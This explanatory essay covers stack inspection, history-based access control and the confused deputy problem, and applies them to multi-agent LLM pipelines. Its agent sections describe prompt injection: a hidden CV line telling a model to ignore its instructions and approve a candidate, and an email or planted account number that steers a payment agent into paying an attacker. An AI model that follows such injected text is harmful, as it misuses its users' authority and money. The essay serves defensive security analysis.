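# Whether stack inspection and history-based access control carry over to LLM agent pipelines

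## Why was checking the immediate caller not enough?

Stack inspection and history-based access control determine, while a program runs, whether one part of it may carry out a dangerous operation such as deleting a file. Stack inspection checks every part of the program that is waiting for the operation to finish, while history-based access control checks every part that has run so far. Browsers that ran Java adopted stack inspection in the late 1990s, Microsoft built it into .NET a few years later, and researchers proposed the history-based method in 2003 because stack inspection missed some attacks. Both methods address an older problem, which is that a program with a permission can use it on behalf of someone without that permission, and a check on that program alone will not detect this. Pipelines of AI agents, in which one agent hands a task to another that can send mail or spend money,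 have the same weakness.

Access control starts from a table of which principals may do what to which objects. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and a permission as one particular form of access, so permission to read a file is distinct from permission to write it. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, use "principal" for people, organizations, programs and cryptographic keys. Programs need their own permissions when people run code written by strangers. Otherwise, a game from an unknown website could read every file the user can read. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, distinguish a program's static rights, which are the most it may ever do and are fixed by the system before the code runs, from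 its current rights, which are what it may do at a given moment.

When one function in a program calls another, the runtime (the software that executes the program) must record where to resume when the called function finishes. It keeps these records in a list called the call stack, adding an entry for each call and removing it when the function returns. If function *a* calls *b* and *b* calls *c*, the stack holds entries for all three while *c* runs. Here *b* is the immediate caller of *c*, and *a* is an indirect one. A check on the immediate caller tests only whether *b* has the permission.

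### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of what can go wrong involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Norm Hardy told this "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", to write files in its own directory. The same directory held the billing records, in a file named BILL. Some user learned of that name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the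 name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's license and allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and none of them works. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new one would require another change to the compiler. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the engineers later granted the license for an unrelated purpose.

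According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the license, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. This is why it is called a "confused deputy", meaning a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. If the operating system had required both the compiler and the user to have permission, BILL would have been safe, but the compiler could not have written its statistics, because the user had no right to write STAT either. Tymshare fixed the problem by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", explicitly choosing one of its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

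Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without a capability for BILL could not pass one.

### Applets and trusted libraries

Almost twenty years after the events at Tymshare, Java brought the same situation to the web browser. Browsers ran applets, small programs that arrived with a web page, in the same runtime as Java's own libraries. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) describes the original policy, under which the runtime trusted code from the local disk completely and code from the network not at all. An applet could not access files, and it could open network connections only to the machine it came from. Yet applets depended on the libraries for nearly everything they did,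 and the libraries called back into applets. In two test workloads, Wallach and colleagues counted roughly 30,000 calls between more trusted and less trusted code per second of processor time.

The immediate caller may not be the code that initiated the operation. Fournet and Gordon (2002), in *Stack Inspection*, give a small example. System code may write to the screen and read files, but an applet may only write to the screen. A library function, `readFile`, checks that its immediate caller has permission to read files before opening one. If the applet calls `readFile` on a file named "secrets", the check fails. But the library also contains `displayFile`, which reads a file and shows it on the screen. When the applet calls `displayFile` on "secrets", the immediate caller of `readFile` is `displayFile`, which is system code with permission to read files, so the check passes and `readFile`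 reads the secret file. The applet has bypassed the check by calling a library function that any code could use.

`displayFile` could check its own caller, but every other library function that leads to a file, directly or through several more calls, would have to do the same. Abadi and Fournet take it as a constraint on any solution that nobody will rewrite every library function, and that only a fraction of the code will ever have been written with security in mind.

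Refusing every file access that begins with an applet would block legitimate ones. Gary McGraw and Edward Felten's 1999 book, *Securing Java*, describes an applet that opens a web address whose contents the browser has already saved on disk. The library should be allowed to read the saved file, even though the applet has no right to read files. Early Java programmers tried to tell such cases apart by writing into the code how many stack entries should lie between the low-level file function and the applet. Wallach and colleagues call these "specific hacks". They were replaced by stack inspection, which examines every caller on the stack and lets trusted code authorize an operation.

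### Agents that act for other agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to turn a request in ordinary language into a plan, choose actions, and revise the plan as results come in. Unlike a conventional program, which follows steps its programmers wrote down, an agent takes steps that depend on the text given to the model at the time.

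The model acts through tool calls. The surrounding software describes the available tools to it, such as a search function, a mailbox or a payment service. The model writes a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and the software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, hold that authorization has to happen at the tool call. In their view, the model's choice of a tool is a proposal, and something outside the model has to decide whether to allow it.

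Many systems divide the work among several agents. An orchestrator splits up the user's request and passes the pieces to sub-agents, one of which might only search documents while another only writes code. According to *DelegateGuard* (2026), developers do this for modularity, specialization, speed and cost, and it passes on authority along with data. An agent pipeline is one or more agents that call tools and pass tasks to one another.

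The delegation chain is the ordered list of principals through which a task passed, from the user to the agent that finally acts. This chain is easy to lose. Surapani and colleagues describe how an orchestrator may give a sub-agent only a partial description of the task, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The service that receives the call can often identify only the credential's holder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a confused deputy among agents depends on the receiving agent treating an upstream request as authorized, and that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

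Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Because the model receives its instructions and the CV as one stream of text with no enforced boundary between them, David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage with an LLM. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, had a fixed set of functions, so a user could choose the file it wrote to but could not make it perform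 a different task.

Papers on LLM agents use "confused deputy" in different senses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it for cases where the agent has a permission that the user lacks, as when an employee asks for everyone's salary and the agent looks it up with its own access to the personnel database. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to an agent with legitimate authority that injected text steers toward an attacker's goal. The difference matters when the user does have the permission. Someone in the accounts department is allowed to pay bills, but an email can still trigger a payment that this person never requested. The party without authority is then whoever wrote the email, and that person is not listed in the table of principals.

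### One payment, three versions

For example, a company might use an agent pipeline to read mail and pay suppliers. A register lists each supplier's account number and the amount due. The static rights are as follows.

| Principal | Read mail | Read supplier register | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | yes | yes | yes |
| Orchestrator | yes | yes | yes |
| Reader agent | yes | no | no |
| Payment agent | no | yes | yes |

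Permission to pay covers any account because the company sometimes takes on new suppliers. In every version below, the payment agent makes the final call to the payment tool.

The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the orchestrator gives the job to the reader agent. One email states that a bill is overdue and that the payment agent should pay it today, to an account given in the email. The reader agent follows the instruction and asks the payment agent to pay. Surapani and colleagues trace a very similar path, from an inbox through an orchestrator to a finance sub-agent. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) also finds Hardy's confused deputy pattern where an agent forwards untrusted content to a more privileged one.

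**Version B.** The user wants to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The orchestrator asks the reader for the account number, and the reader returns one that an attacker has planted in an email. After the reader has finished, the orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay that account. The email need not contain any instruction, because a convincing invoice with a false account number is enough.

In Version C, the user wants to know how many messages are unread and also wants to pay a supplier. The reader returns a count and does nothing else. The orchestrator then orders the payment, taking the account number and amount from the supplier register. The company built the pipeline to make this kind of payment.

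If the payment tool checks only its immediate caller, it allows all three calls, because each comes from the payment agent, which is permitted to pay.

Software in common use does about this much by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three packages for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools or actions an agent has available, but none has a mandatory check on whether a particular call with particular arguments is allowed, unless a developer adds one. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant account, LangChain's normal machinery accepted a tool call that redirected payouts to an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic wrote that call in advance, so the demonstration tested the software around the model, not how often a model would produce such a call. A companion test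 of 27 models measured how often they attempted a forbidden action when injected text presented it as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted it in 60 percent of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

Mellafe Zuvic proposes a filter that compares the arguments of each call with a list of approved values. It would stop a planted account number if the company can list in advance every account it will ever pay. Removing the payment agent's permission to pay would also stop versions A and B, along with version C. A check on the immediate caller can't distinguish the three payments, because each involves the same agent, the same permission and a well-formed account number. Distinguishing them requires information from further upstream, such as who asked for the payment or where the account number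 came from.

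## How does stack inspection decide whether to allow a call?

When code is about to perform a dangerous operation, stack inspection searches the call stack for a caller that lacks permission and refuses the operation if it finds one. The search stops early if it reaches a caller that has the permission and has taken responsibility for the operation. Netscape, Microsoft and Sun each built a version of this for Java. Wallach and Felten described the algorithm the three versions share and showed how it corresponds to proving statements in a formal logic. They used the logic to derive a way to reach the same decisions without searching the stack.

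### The search

The entries on the stack are called frames. The runtime labels each frame with a principal, in practice the key that signed the function's code, and a policy lists each principal's static rights. In Sun's version, the policy can also depend on where the code came from. *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (Gong and Schemers, 1998) gives a sample policy that lets any code from one web address read and write files in /tmp and connect to machines at sun.com. A permission can be broader than the request, so permission to read everything in /tmp is enough to read /tmp/x.txt.

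Programs use four operations, which had different names in each company's version. In Netscape's version they are:

- `checkPrivilege(R)`, which a library calls before it touches a protected resource R, and which starts the search;
- `enablePrivilege(R)`, which marks the current frame to record that its code takes responsibility for using R;
- `disablePrivilege(R)`, which marks the current frame so that the search will not reach an earlier `enablePrivilege(R)`;
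- `revertPrivilege(R)`, which removes the current frame's marks.

Enabling a privilege, which Fournet and Gordon call a grant, is a form of privilege amplification. Java programmers came to know it as `doPrivileged`. Sun's first version applied a grant to everything the code was permitted to do. Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture*, which documents a much later release, also describes grants limited to chosen permissions. If a limited grant does not cover the request, the search continues to older frames.

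Privileges are marked on stack frames so that the mark disappears when the function returns. In Wallach and colleagues' first design, a privilege stayed enabled until the code disabled it, so a programmer who forgot to do so on one path out of a function, such as the path taken after an error, would have left it enabled forever. Marking frames still left what they call luring attacks, in which trusted code enables a privilege and is then tricked into calling untrusted code, which uses the privilege. Because libraries call back into applets, for example when the user clicks a button, the search had to take these calls into account.

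The search runs from the newest frame to the oldest. At each frame the runtime does the following:

1. If the policy does not give the frame's principal the permission, it refuses access.
2. Otherwise, if the frame has a grant for the resource, it allows access.
3. Otherwise, if the frame has disabled the privilege, it refuses access.
4. Otherwise, it moves on to the next older frame.

The policy test comes first, so a grant has no effect if the code making it lacks the permission. Netscape's version also refused such a grant when the code attempted it.

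If the search passed the oldest frame without finding a grant, a disabled privilege or a principal without permission, Netscape refused access, while Microsoft and Sun allowed it. Netscape's choice follows the principle of least privilege, since code has to enable a privilege before using it. Microsoft and Sun's choice let existing programs run unchanged. *Securing Java* explains that Microsoft and Sun wanted signed applications to use their permissions without adding any grants, whereas Netscape had no such need because its browser did not run stand-alone applications.

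### Two stacks

In Fournet and Gordon's example, system code may write to the screen and read files, while an applet may only write to the screen. The library function `displayFile` calls `readFile`, which checks for permission to read files. Another system function, `readVersion`, grants itself that permission and then calls `readFile` on one fixed file that contains the operating system's version number. The table shows the steps of the search when an applet calls each function.

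| Frame, newest first | Applet calls `displayFile("secrets")` | Applet calls `readVersion()` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `readFile`: has permission, no grant, continue | `readFile`: has permission, no grant, continue |
| 2 | `displayFile`: has permission, no grant, continue | `readVersion`: has permission and a grant, **allow** |
| 3 | Applet: no permission, **refuse** | Applet: not examined |

A check on the immediate caller would have allowed both reads. The search refuses the first because it reaches the applet. It allows the second because the programmer who wrote `readVersion` decided that any code may get the version number, and designed the function so that the caller cannot choose the file.

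The same arrangement would have protected the billing records at Tymshare. The compiler would have made a grant only around the code that wrote statistics to STAT. It would have written the debugging output without a grant, so the search would have continued to the user, who had no right to write BILL. A grant therefore serves the same purpose as Hardy's "switch hats" call, and the search is a safe default for code that never switches.

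A luring attack puts the frames in a different order. Suppose `readVersion` makes its grant and then calls an applet function, which calls `readFile`. The runtime checks `readFile` first and the applet second, and refuses access before it reaches the grant. Untrusted code can therefore use a caller's grant only for permissions it already has.

If system code calls `displayFile` with no applet on the stack, every frame has permission but none has a grant. In this case, Sun's version allows the read and Netscape's refuses it.

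### Computing the rights in advance

The "lazy" form of stack inspection searches the stack only when a check occurs. In the "eager" form, the runtime keeps a set of current rights and updates it as functions start and finish, so a check only has to look in the set. In Fournet and Gordon's rules for updating the set, *C* is the current rights and *S* is the static rights of the code now running.

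- On a call to a function with static rights *S′*, the current rights become *C* ∩ *S′*, the rights that are in both sets.
- On a grant of the permissions *G*, they become *C* ∪ (*G* ∩ *S*), so code can add only permissions in its own static rights.
- On a return, they go back to what they were before the call.

In the first stack above, the applet starts with only the permission to write to the screen. Calling `displayFile` and then `readFile` adds no permissions, because an intersection can only remove them. The check for file access therefore fails. In the second stack, `readVersion` also starts with only the screen permission, but its grant adds the file permission. `readFile` keeps both permissions, so the check succeeds. When `readVersion` returns, the applet again has only the screen permission.

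*A Simple Semantics and Static Analysis for Stack Inspection* (Banerjee and Naumann, 2013) writes the search as a formula, which helps show why the two forms agree. A permission *p* passes the check if *p* is in the static rights of the newest frame and either that frame has granted *p* or *p* passes the check on the rest of the stack. Let *C* be the set of permissions that pass on the rest of the stack. For a new frame with static rights *S* and grants *G*, the set that passes is *S* ∩ (*G* ∪ *C*), which equals (*S* ∩ *C*) ∪ (*G* ∩ *S*). The first part is the eager rule for a call and the second is the eager rule for a grant. Fournet and Gordon proved the equivalence for their model language, and Banerjee and Naumann proved it by a different method for a similar one.

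Fournet and Gordon start with every permission, which gives Sun's and Microsoft's default behavior. Banerjee and Naumann start with none, as Netscape did by default, so a permission has to come from a grant.

In one example, a user may change a password but may not write to the password file. The user's program has the static rights {change}, and the administrator's code has {change, write}. If the user's program calls the file-writing function directly, the check for "write" fails. It still fails if the program first tries to grant itself "write", because a grant has no effect outside the program's static rights. To change the password properly, the program grants itself "change" and calls the administrator's password function. That function checks for "change", grants itself "write", and calls the file-writing function, where the check for "write" now succeeds.

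Sun chose the lazy form. Gong and Schemers reasoned that calls between differently trusted code are far more common than permission checks, so most of the updates in an eager version would be wasted.

### The logic of "says" and "speaks for"

Critics called stack inspection ad hoc because its definition depended on details of Java's implementation. Wallach and Felten responded by translating it into a logic for access control that Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin had published in 1993.

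In this logic, "*A* says *s*" means that one may act as if the principal *A* supports the statement *s*. The statement may still be false, since *A* may be careless or malicious. "*A* speaks for *B*" means that whenever *A* makes a statement, one may assume that *B* supports it too, so *A* has at least as much authority as *B*. Ok(file) means that file access should be allowed in the present context.

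Wallach and Felten treat each protected resource as a principal that makes no statements itself. The policy entry "system code may read files" becomes "system code speaks for file". By axiom, "file says Ok(file)" implies Ok(file). Every stack frame speaks for the key that signed its code.

Each frame also has a set of statements called its belief set. A grant adds Ok(file) to the set. When one frame calls another, the new frame receives all of the caller's statements with the caller's name in front. If a frame *V* has Ok(file) and calls *W*, *W* starts with "*V* says Ok(file)". If *W* calls *X*, *X* starts with "*W* says *V* says Ok(file)". Disabling a privilege removes every statement about it. The oldest frame starts with an empty set in Netscape's version, and with an Ok for every resource in Sun's and Microsoft's.

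The runtime allows access only if it can derive Ok(file) from these statements and the policy. No general procedure can decide such questions for the whole logic, but stack inspection needs only a small part of it, which a simple procedure can handle. The procedure draws an arrow from each principal to each principal it speaks for. It then looks for a statement ending in Ok(file) in which every named frame has a path of arrows to "file".

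For the call to `readVersion`, the frame of `readFile` contains "`readVersion` says Ok(file)". The `readVersion` frame speaks for system code, which speaks for file, so the proof succeeds. For the call to `displayFile` in Sun's version, suppose the applet is the oldest frame and so starts with Ok(file). By the time `readFile` runs, this has become "`displayFile` says the applet says Ok(file)". No chain of "speaks for" relations connects the applet to file, so the runtime refuses access.

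Wallach and Felten proved that this procedure always finishes and gives the same answers as the stack search. They also proved that it is sound: whenever it allows an access, a proof of Ok for that resource exists in the logic. They conjectured the converse, that whenever it refuses an access no proof exists, but could not fully prove it. If the conjecture is false, the runtime may refuse some accesses that the logic would justify, but it still will not allow any unjustified ones.

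The logic treats every grant by an authorized principal as a valid reason to allow access, so even a careless grant produces a valid proof. The soundness theorem shows that the runtime applies the policy and the grants correctly, but not that the programmer should have made those grants. Banerjee and Naumann agree that the logic partly explains what the mechanism achieves, but they think that finding security errors and justifying compiler optimizations do not need so much theory.

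### Passing the rights as an argument

The lazy form works only if the stack in memory matches the calls in the source program, and compilers often change the stack to save time or space. For example, when a function ends by calling another function, a compiler can discard the first function's frame before the call. Fournet and Gordon use their examples to show that this can make the runtime allow a read it should refuse, or refuse one it should allow. If an applet ends by calling `displayFile("secrets")` and the runtime discards the applet's frame, the search finds only system code and allows the read. If `readVersion` ends by calling `readFile`, discarding its frame also discards its grant, and the runtime refuses the read. Most implementations of stack inspection therefore restrict or forbid this optimization.

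Wallach and Felten's alternative, security-passing style, starts from the observation that reordering the names in a belief set's statements, or removing repeated names, never changes the outcome. There are finitely many principals and resources, so once each statement is in a standard order without repeats, only finitely many belief sets are possible. Gong and Schemers used similar facts to speed up Sun's search, which examined each distinct source of code only once.

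A program can therefore represent the whole security state as one value from a finite list. In security-passing style, every function takes this value as an extra, hidden argument. A call computes the new value and passes it on, a grant changes the value for the current function, and a return needs no extra step because the caller still has its own copy. A trusted component adds the argument by rewriting each program as the runtime loads it. The rewritten program is ordinary Java code that runs on any Java runtime, and a compiler can inline its functions or discard its frames without affecting security. Fournet and Gordon describe their eager rules as a direct account of the same idea, with the set of current rights as the hidden argument.

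In 1998 Wallach and Felten were still building the rewriting tool. *SAFKASI*, a later paper by Wallach, Appel and Felten, reported a working prototype that performed reasonably well, although the ordinary stack search was still faster.

### New threads

A program can start a new thread, a second sequence of calls that runs alongside the first and has its own stack. If that stack started empty, an applet could keep its own frames out of the search by getting a library to do the work in a new thread. Every frame there would be system code, so the search would reach the end of the stack and Sun's default would allow access.

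Sun and Microsoft therefore treated the start of a thread like a function call, so the first frame of the new stack receives the belief set of the frame that created the thread. When the runtime searches the stack, it checks the new thread's own frames and then the callers that were on the parent's stack. A thread started by a child thread inherits from both its parent and its grandparent. Oracle's documentation specifies that the runtime records the parent's state when the thread is created, not when it first runs, because that state may have changed by then.

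Netscape gave a new thread an empty belief set. This was safe under Netscape's default, because a thread without a grant could not do anything dangerous.

Inheritance does not help when a thread asks another thread that is already running to do something for it. Java lets the first thread take a snapshot of its calling context and send it with the request. The second thread can then check permissions against the snapshot. Inheritance is automatic, but a programmer has to write the code for the snapshot and the check.

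### Calls to another machine

Wallach and Felten extended the logic to remote procedure calls, in which a program calls a function on another computer, but they had not yet built this design when they published it. The two machines first set up an encrypted channel, which lets each prove that it holds a particular key. The calling machine then sends the belief set of the calling frame. Because the receiving machine has no information about the caller's individual frames, the caller replaces each frame's name with the key that signed its code. It also leaves out statements by unsigned code, which has no authority. The receiver adds the calling machine's key to the front of every statement it receives.

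Suppose code signed by a company called Acme is running on machine *M*, grants itself file access, and calls a function on machine *N*. *N* receives the grant as the statement "*M* says Acme says Ok(file)". *N* allows the access only if its own policy trusts both *M* and Acme with files.

A hostile machine *M* can send any statement to *N*, but false statements gain it no extra access. The strongest statement *M* can send is Ok(file) with no other names, which arrives as "*M* says Ok(file)". This requires no false claim, because any machine may authorize an access in its own name, and it has no effect if *N* does not trust *M* with files. Falsely naming other callers would only make access harder to get, since *N* would have to trust each of them too. Wallach and Felten assume that the communication protocol prevents *M* from sending a logical contradiction, from which anything would follow.

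Hostile code on an honest machine gains nothing either. It can grant itself file access, but the honest machine sends that statement to *N* with the hostile code's key attached, and *N* makes the same decision as if the code were running on *N*.

If *N* does trust *M* with files, though, *M* can leave an untrusted caller out of the message without *N* detecting it. In the logic, this does not count as an attack, because *M* could have requested the same file for itself. But *N*'s check covers the callers before *M* only if *M* reports them accurately.

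### What the search protects

Banerjee and Naumann, in *History-based Access Control and Secure Information Flow*, describe stack inspection as useful for protecting trusted callees from untrusted callers. In their example, adapted from Abadi and Fournet, an applet without permission to change files calls a library function named `CleanUp` and gives it the name of the password file. `CleanUp` passes the name to `Delete`, which checks for the permission. The check fails because the applet is on the stack, so the password file is not deleted, even though `CleanUp` contains no security code. This meets Abadi and Fournet's requirement that nobody should have to rewrite every library function.

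Fournet and Gordon found it surprisingly hard to turn this protection into a general theorem. Their theorem for ordinary stack inspection applies to programs in which no code grants a permission beyond the static rights of the untrusted code, every dangerous operation comes after a check for a permission outside those rights, and trusted code discards the results of untrusted functions. If such a program performs a dangerous operation, it would still do so with the untrusted calls deleted, so the untrusted code cannot be the cause.

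The first condition excludes functions like `readVersion`, whose safety depends on whether its author made the grant wisely. The third excludes much ordinary code, because programs usually call functions to use their results. Abadi and Fournet point out that trusted code may call an untrusted function, receive a file name from it, and then delete that file. The untrusted function has returned by then and its frame is gone, so the search finds only trusted callers and allows the deletion.

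## How does history-based access control differ from stack inspection?

Under history-based access control, code that has already returned still limits what the program may do. The runtime takes rights away when less trusted code runs and does not give them back when that code returns. Abadi and Fournet designed the method for cases in which *A* calls *B*, *B* returns, and *A* then calls *C*. The call to *C* may depend on what *B* returned or changed, but *B* is no longer on the stack, so stack inspection does not check its rights.

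In theory, *A* could check what *B* did. Abadi and Fournet consider this impractical, partly because it would again mean rewriting library functions. The programmer writing *A* may also not know which code *B* will be, since the runtime sometimes chooses the function only when the call happens. Version B of the supplier payment follows the same sequence, with the reader agent returning a false account number and finishing before the payment agent acts.

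### A file name, an object and an error

In Abadi and Fournet's main example, a plug-in is supposed to give a trusted program the name of a temporary file. It returns the name of the password file instead, and the program then tries to delete that file. Suppose the program's static rights are {screen, delete} and the plug-in's are {screen}. The current rights then change as follows.

| Step | Stack inspection | History-based access control |
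|---|---|---|
| Program starts | screen, delete | screen, delete |
| Plug-in runs | screen | screen |
| Plug-in returns | screen, delete | screen |
| Program calls `Delete` | allowed | refused |

If the program keeps the file name in a variable that the plug-in can change, the plug-in can set it to the password file's name without returning anything. The history-based method refuses to delete the file in this case too, because the current rights depend on which code has run, not on what that code did.

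In another of Abadi and Fournet's examples, the untrusted code returns an object. A trusted library defines a class, `Task`, that stores a file name and has a method, `Start`, that deletes the file. An applet creates a `Task` for the password file and returns it to the main program, which calls `Start`. Because the applet has already returned, every function on the stack is trusted, and stack inspection allows the deletion. The main program cannot test for the danger, because the file name is hidden inside the object and the programmer may not know that `Start` deletes files. The library that defines `Task` could check permissions when the applet creates the object, but the rules about which permission a deletion needs belong to the file library. They note that programs with graphical interfaces often use objects this way.

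A plug-in can also attack by reporting an error. When a function reports an error, the runtime discards its frame and jumps to a handler, which is code in one of the function's callers. Suppose a trusted class calls a method named `proceed` and, if it fails, deletes a temporary file whose name is in a variable. A plug-in replaces `proceed` with a version that sets the variable to the name of the password file and then falsely reports that the computer is out of memory. Under stack inspection, the handler deletes the password file because no untrusted frame remains on the stack. A careful programmer would have to treat every error as possibly caused by an attacker. Under the history-based method, the handler starts with no more than the plug-in's static rights, so the deletion fails.

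### The update rule

In both methods, a call intersects the current rights with the called function's static rights. They differ in what happens when the function ends, normally or with an error. Let *C*₀ be the caller's rights before the call and *C*₁ the called function's rights when it ends.

- Under stack inspection, the caller continues with *C*₀.
- Under history-based access control, the caller continues with *C*₀ ∩ *C*₁.

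Banerjee and Naumann call stack inspection "functional" because each function receives the rights as an argument and cannot change its caller's copy. They call history-based access control "imperative" because the rights are a variable that all code may change.

Abadi and Fournet propose keeping that variable for each thread. A new thread starts with its parent's rights, and when two threads join, the result has only the rights that both had. A permission check reads the variable instead of searching the stack. Compilers can therefore discard a function's frame before its final call, which would be unsafe under stack inspection. The runtime can also skip the intersection whenever the called function's static rights already include all the current rights, as happens when one fully trusted function calls another. Abadi and Fournet had written code for parts of this design but had not built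 it into .NET, and they reported no speed measurements.

They also adopt a calling convention that requires the current rights after a call to be a subset of the rights before it. Given this convention and the same static rights, the history-based rights are never larger than those under stack inspection. For the same sequence of calls, both methods start with equal rights, intersect them with the same sets at each call, and add the same permissions at each grant. On a return, stack inspection restores the set from before the call, while the history-based set is at most what it was before the call. So if the history-based set was no larger than the stack inspection set before the call, it is still no larger afterwards.

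Without the convention, a function could raise its rights and return, leaving its caller with rights that stack inspection would have removed. With the convention, Abadi and Fournet expect a program written for stack inspection to be at least as secure under history-based access control, though it might stop more often with a security error.

Tracking code that has already returned also allows a stronger guarantee. Fournet and Gordon's theorem for stack inspection required trusted code to discard untrusted results. They also tried a stricter rule that keeps an untrusted function's frame attached to every computation that uses its result. They proved that under this rule, for programs that don't grant extra permissions, a dangerous operation happens exactly when it would have happened if all the untrusted code were replaced by a harmless constant, even if trusted code uses the untrusted results.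 Abadi and Fournet describe their model as roughly an elaboration of one of these variants, simplified to track which code runs rather than where each value goes.

### Grant and Accept

If rights could only shrink, a long-running program would soon be unable to do anything. Abadi and Fournet therefore provide two forms of privilege amplification for blocks of code. In the definitions below, *P* is a set of permissions chosen from the static rights of the code that contains the block, *C*₀ is the current rights before the block runs, and *C*₁ is the current rights when it finishes.

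| | Rights when the block starts | Rights after the block |
|---|---|---|
| `Grant(P)` | *C*₀ ∪ *P* | *C*₀ ∩ *C*₁ |
| `Accept(P)` | *C*₀ | *C*₁ ∪ (*C*₀ ∩ *P*) |

Grant temporarily gives extra rights to trusted code that runs after less trusted code, usually because the less trusted code called it. It corresponds to `doPrivileged` in Java and Assert in .NET. Suppose a library function has the static rights {screen, delete} and an applet with only {screen} calls it. Inside `Grant(delete)` the function has both permissions, and afterwards it has only {screen} again. If the block calls a plug-in with no rights, the current rights become empty and stay empty after the block, because Grant does not restore rights lost while the block runs.

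Accept undoes such a loss, but it can restore only rights that were held at the start of its block. It is for trusted code that calls less trusted code and whose programmer vouches for the outcome. If the main program puts its call to the plug-in inside `Accept(delete)`, the rights fall to {screen} while the plug-in runs. When the block ends normally, the program gets back the delete permission, so the rights are {screen} ∪ {delete}. If an applet had called the main program, the rights before the block would already have been {screen}, and Accept could not have added the delete permission.

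Code that uses Accept is responsible for everything the block may have done to the rest of the program, so it should check the result before the block ends. In Abadi and Fournet's example, a trusted function gets a number from untrusted code inside an Accept block and raises an error if the number is negative. Accept restores no rights if an error leaves the block. If the number passes the check, the function's caller has the same rights as if the trusted function had produced the number itself.

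A plug-in cannot use either operation to exceed its static rights. The security policy can also bar untrusted code from using them, or name permissions that no code may ever recover. Windows already had a coarse mechanism for permanently reducing a process's rights, called restricted tokens. A process carries one or more sets of identities, and Windows allows an access only if every set would allow it. A program can add a set to narrow its rights, but it cannot recover them and must ask another process to perform any action that requires them. Abadi and Fournet consider the explicit step for recovering rights in their model useful for auditing, because it identifies the code to blame if something goes wrong.

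### Getting one method from the other

Either method can reproduce the other's treatment of returns. To get stack inspection from the history-based method, a programmer puts Accept around every call that might reduce the current rights. For example, a program that runs an applet inside an Accept block regains its permission to use a database when the applet returns, as it would under stack inspection. Errors need extra care because Accept, unlike stack inspection, does not restore the rights after an error.

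Abadi and Fournet believed that existing libraries contained few calls that would need an Accept. In 2003 there were not many partially trusted libraries, and trusted libraries seldom relied on untrusted code. However, Abadi and Fournet did not count the calls, so how much existing code would have needed an Accept is unknown.

For stack inspection to protect against an untrusted function's result, the programmer has to keep that function on the stack while other code uses the result. The trusted program can do this by giving the plug-in a function to call with the file name, instead of waiting for the plug-in to return it. When this function tries to delete the file, the plug-in is one of its callers, so an ordinary stack search blocks the deletion. Programmers call this continuation-passing style. Abadi and Fournet think it practical only for a few sensitive functions, because each one must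 be rewritten along with the code that uses it. Fournet and Gordon also suggested it for individual functions, but saw little practical interest in converting a whole program, because an efficient implementation would no longer keep the stack that the search needs.

### Histories of sensitive requests

The phrase "history-based access control" predates Abadi and Fournet's model and originally meant something else. *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) described Deeds, a system for Java that recorded the sensitive requests each program had made. One of its policies lets a program read local files as long as it has never opened a network connection, and open a connection as long as it has never read a local file. This prevents the program from reading a file and then sending the contents away. The policy does not depend on who wrote the code or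 which functions called which.

For this policy, Deeds stores two yes-or-no values, one for files and one for connections, rather than a full log. A policy consists of handlers, small pieces of code that run when a program makes a certain kind of request. Each handler updates its record and may veto the request, and Deeds refuses any request that has no handler to approve it. Edjlali and colleagues timed a program that repeatedly opened and closed files, and found that ten handlers added less than 5 percent to the running time.

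Another Deeds policy classifies programs by their behavior as browsers, editors or command shells. A browser may connect to remote sites, an editor may change files it has created, and a command shell may start other programs. A new program can begin as any of these, but its early requests determine its class, and Deeds then refuses requests that belong to the other classes. An unknown program can therefore have useful rights without having all of them at once.

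*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes such monitors in general terms as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the program's next step. If the rule provides no next state, the monitor stops the program before it takes the step. To forbid sending messages after reading a file, the automaton needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, which has no transition for sending a message.

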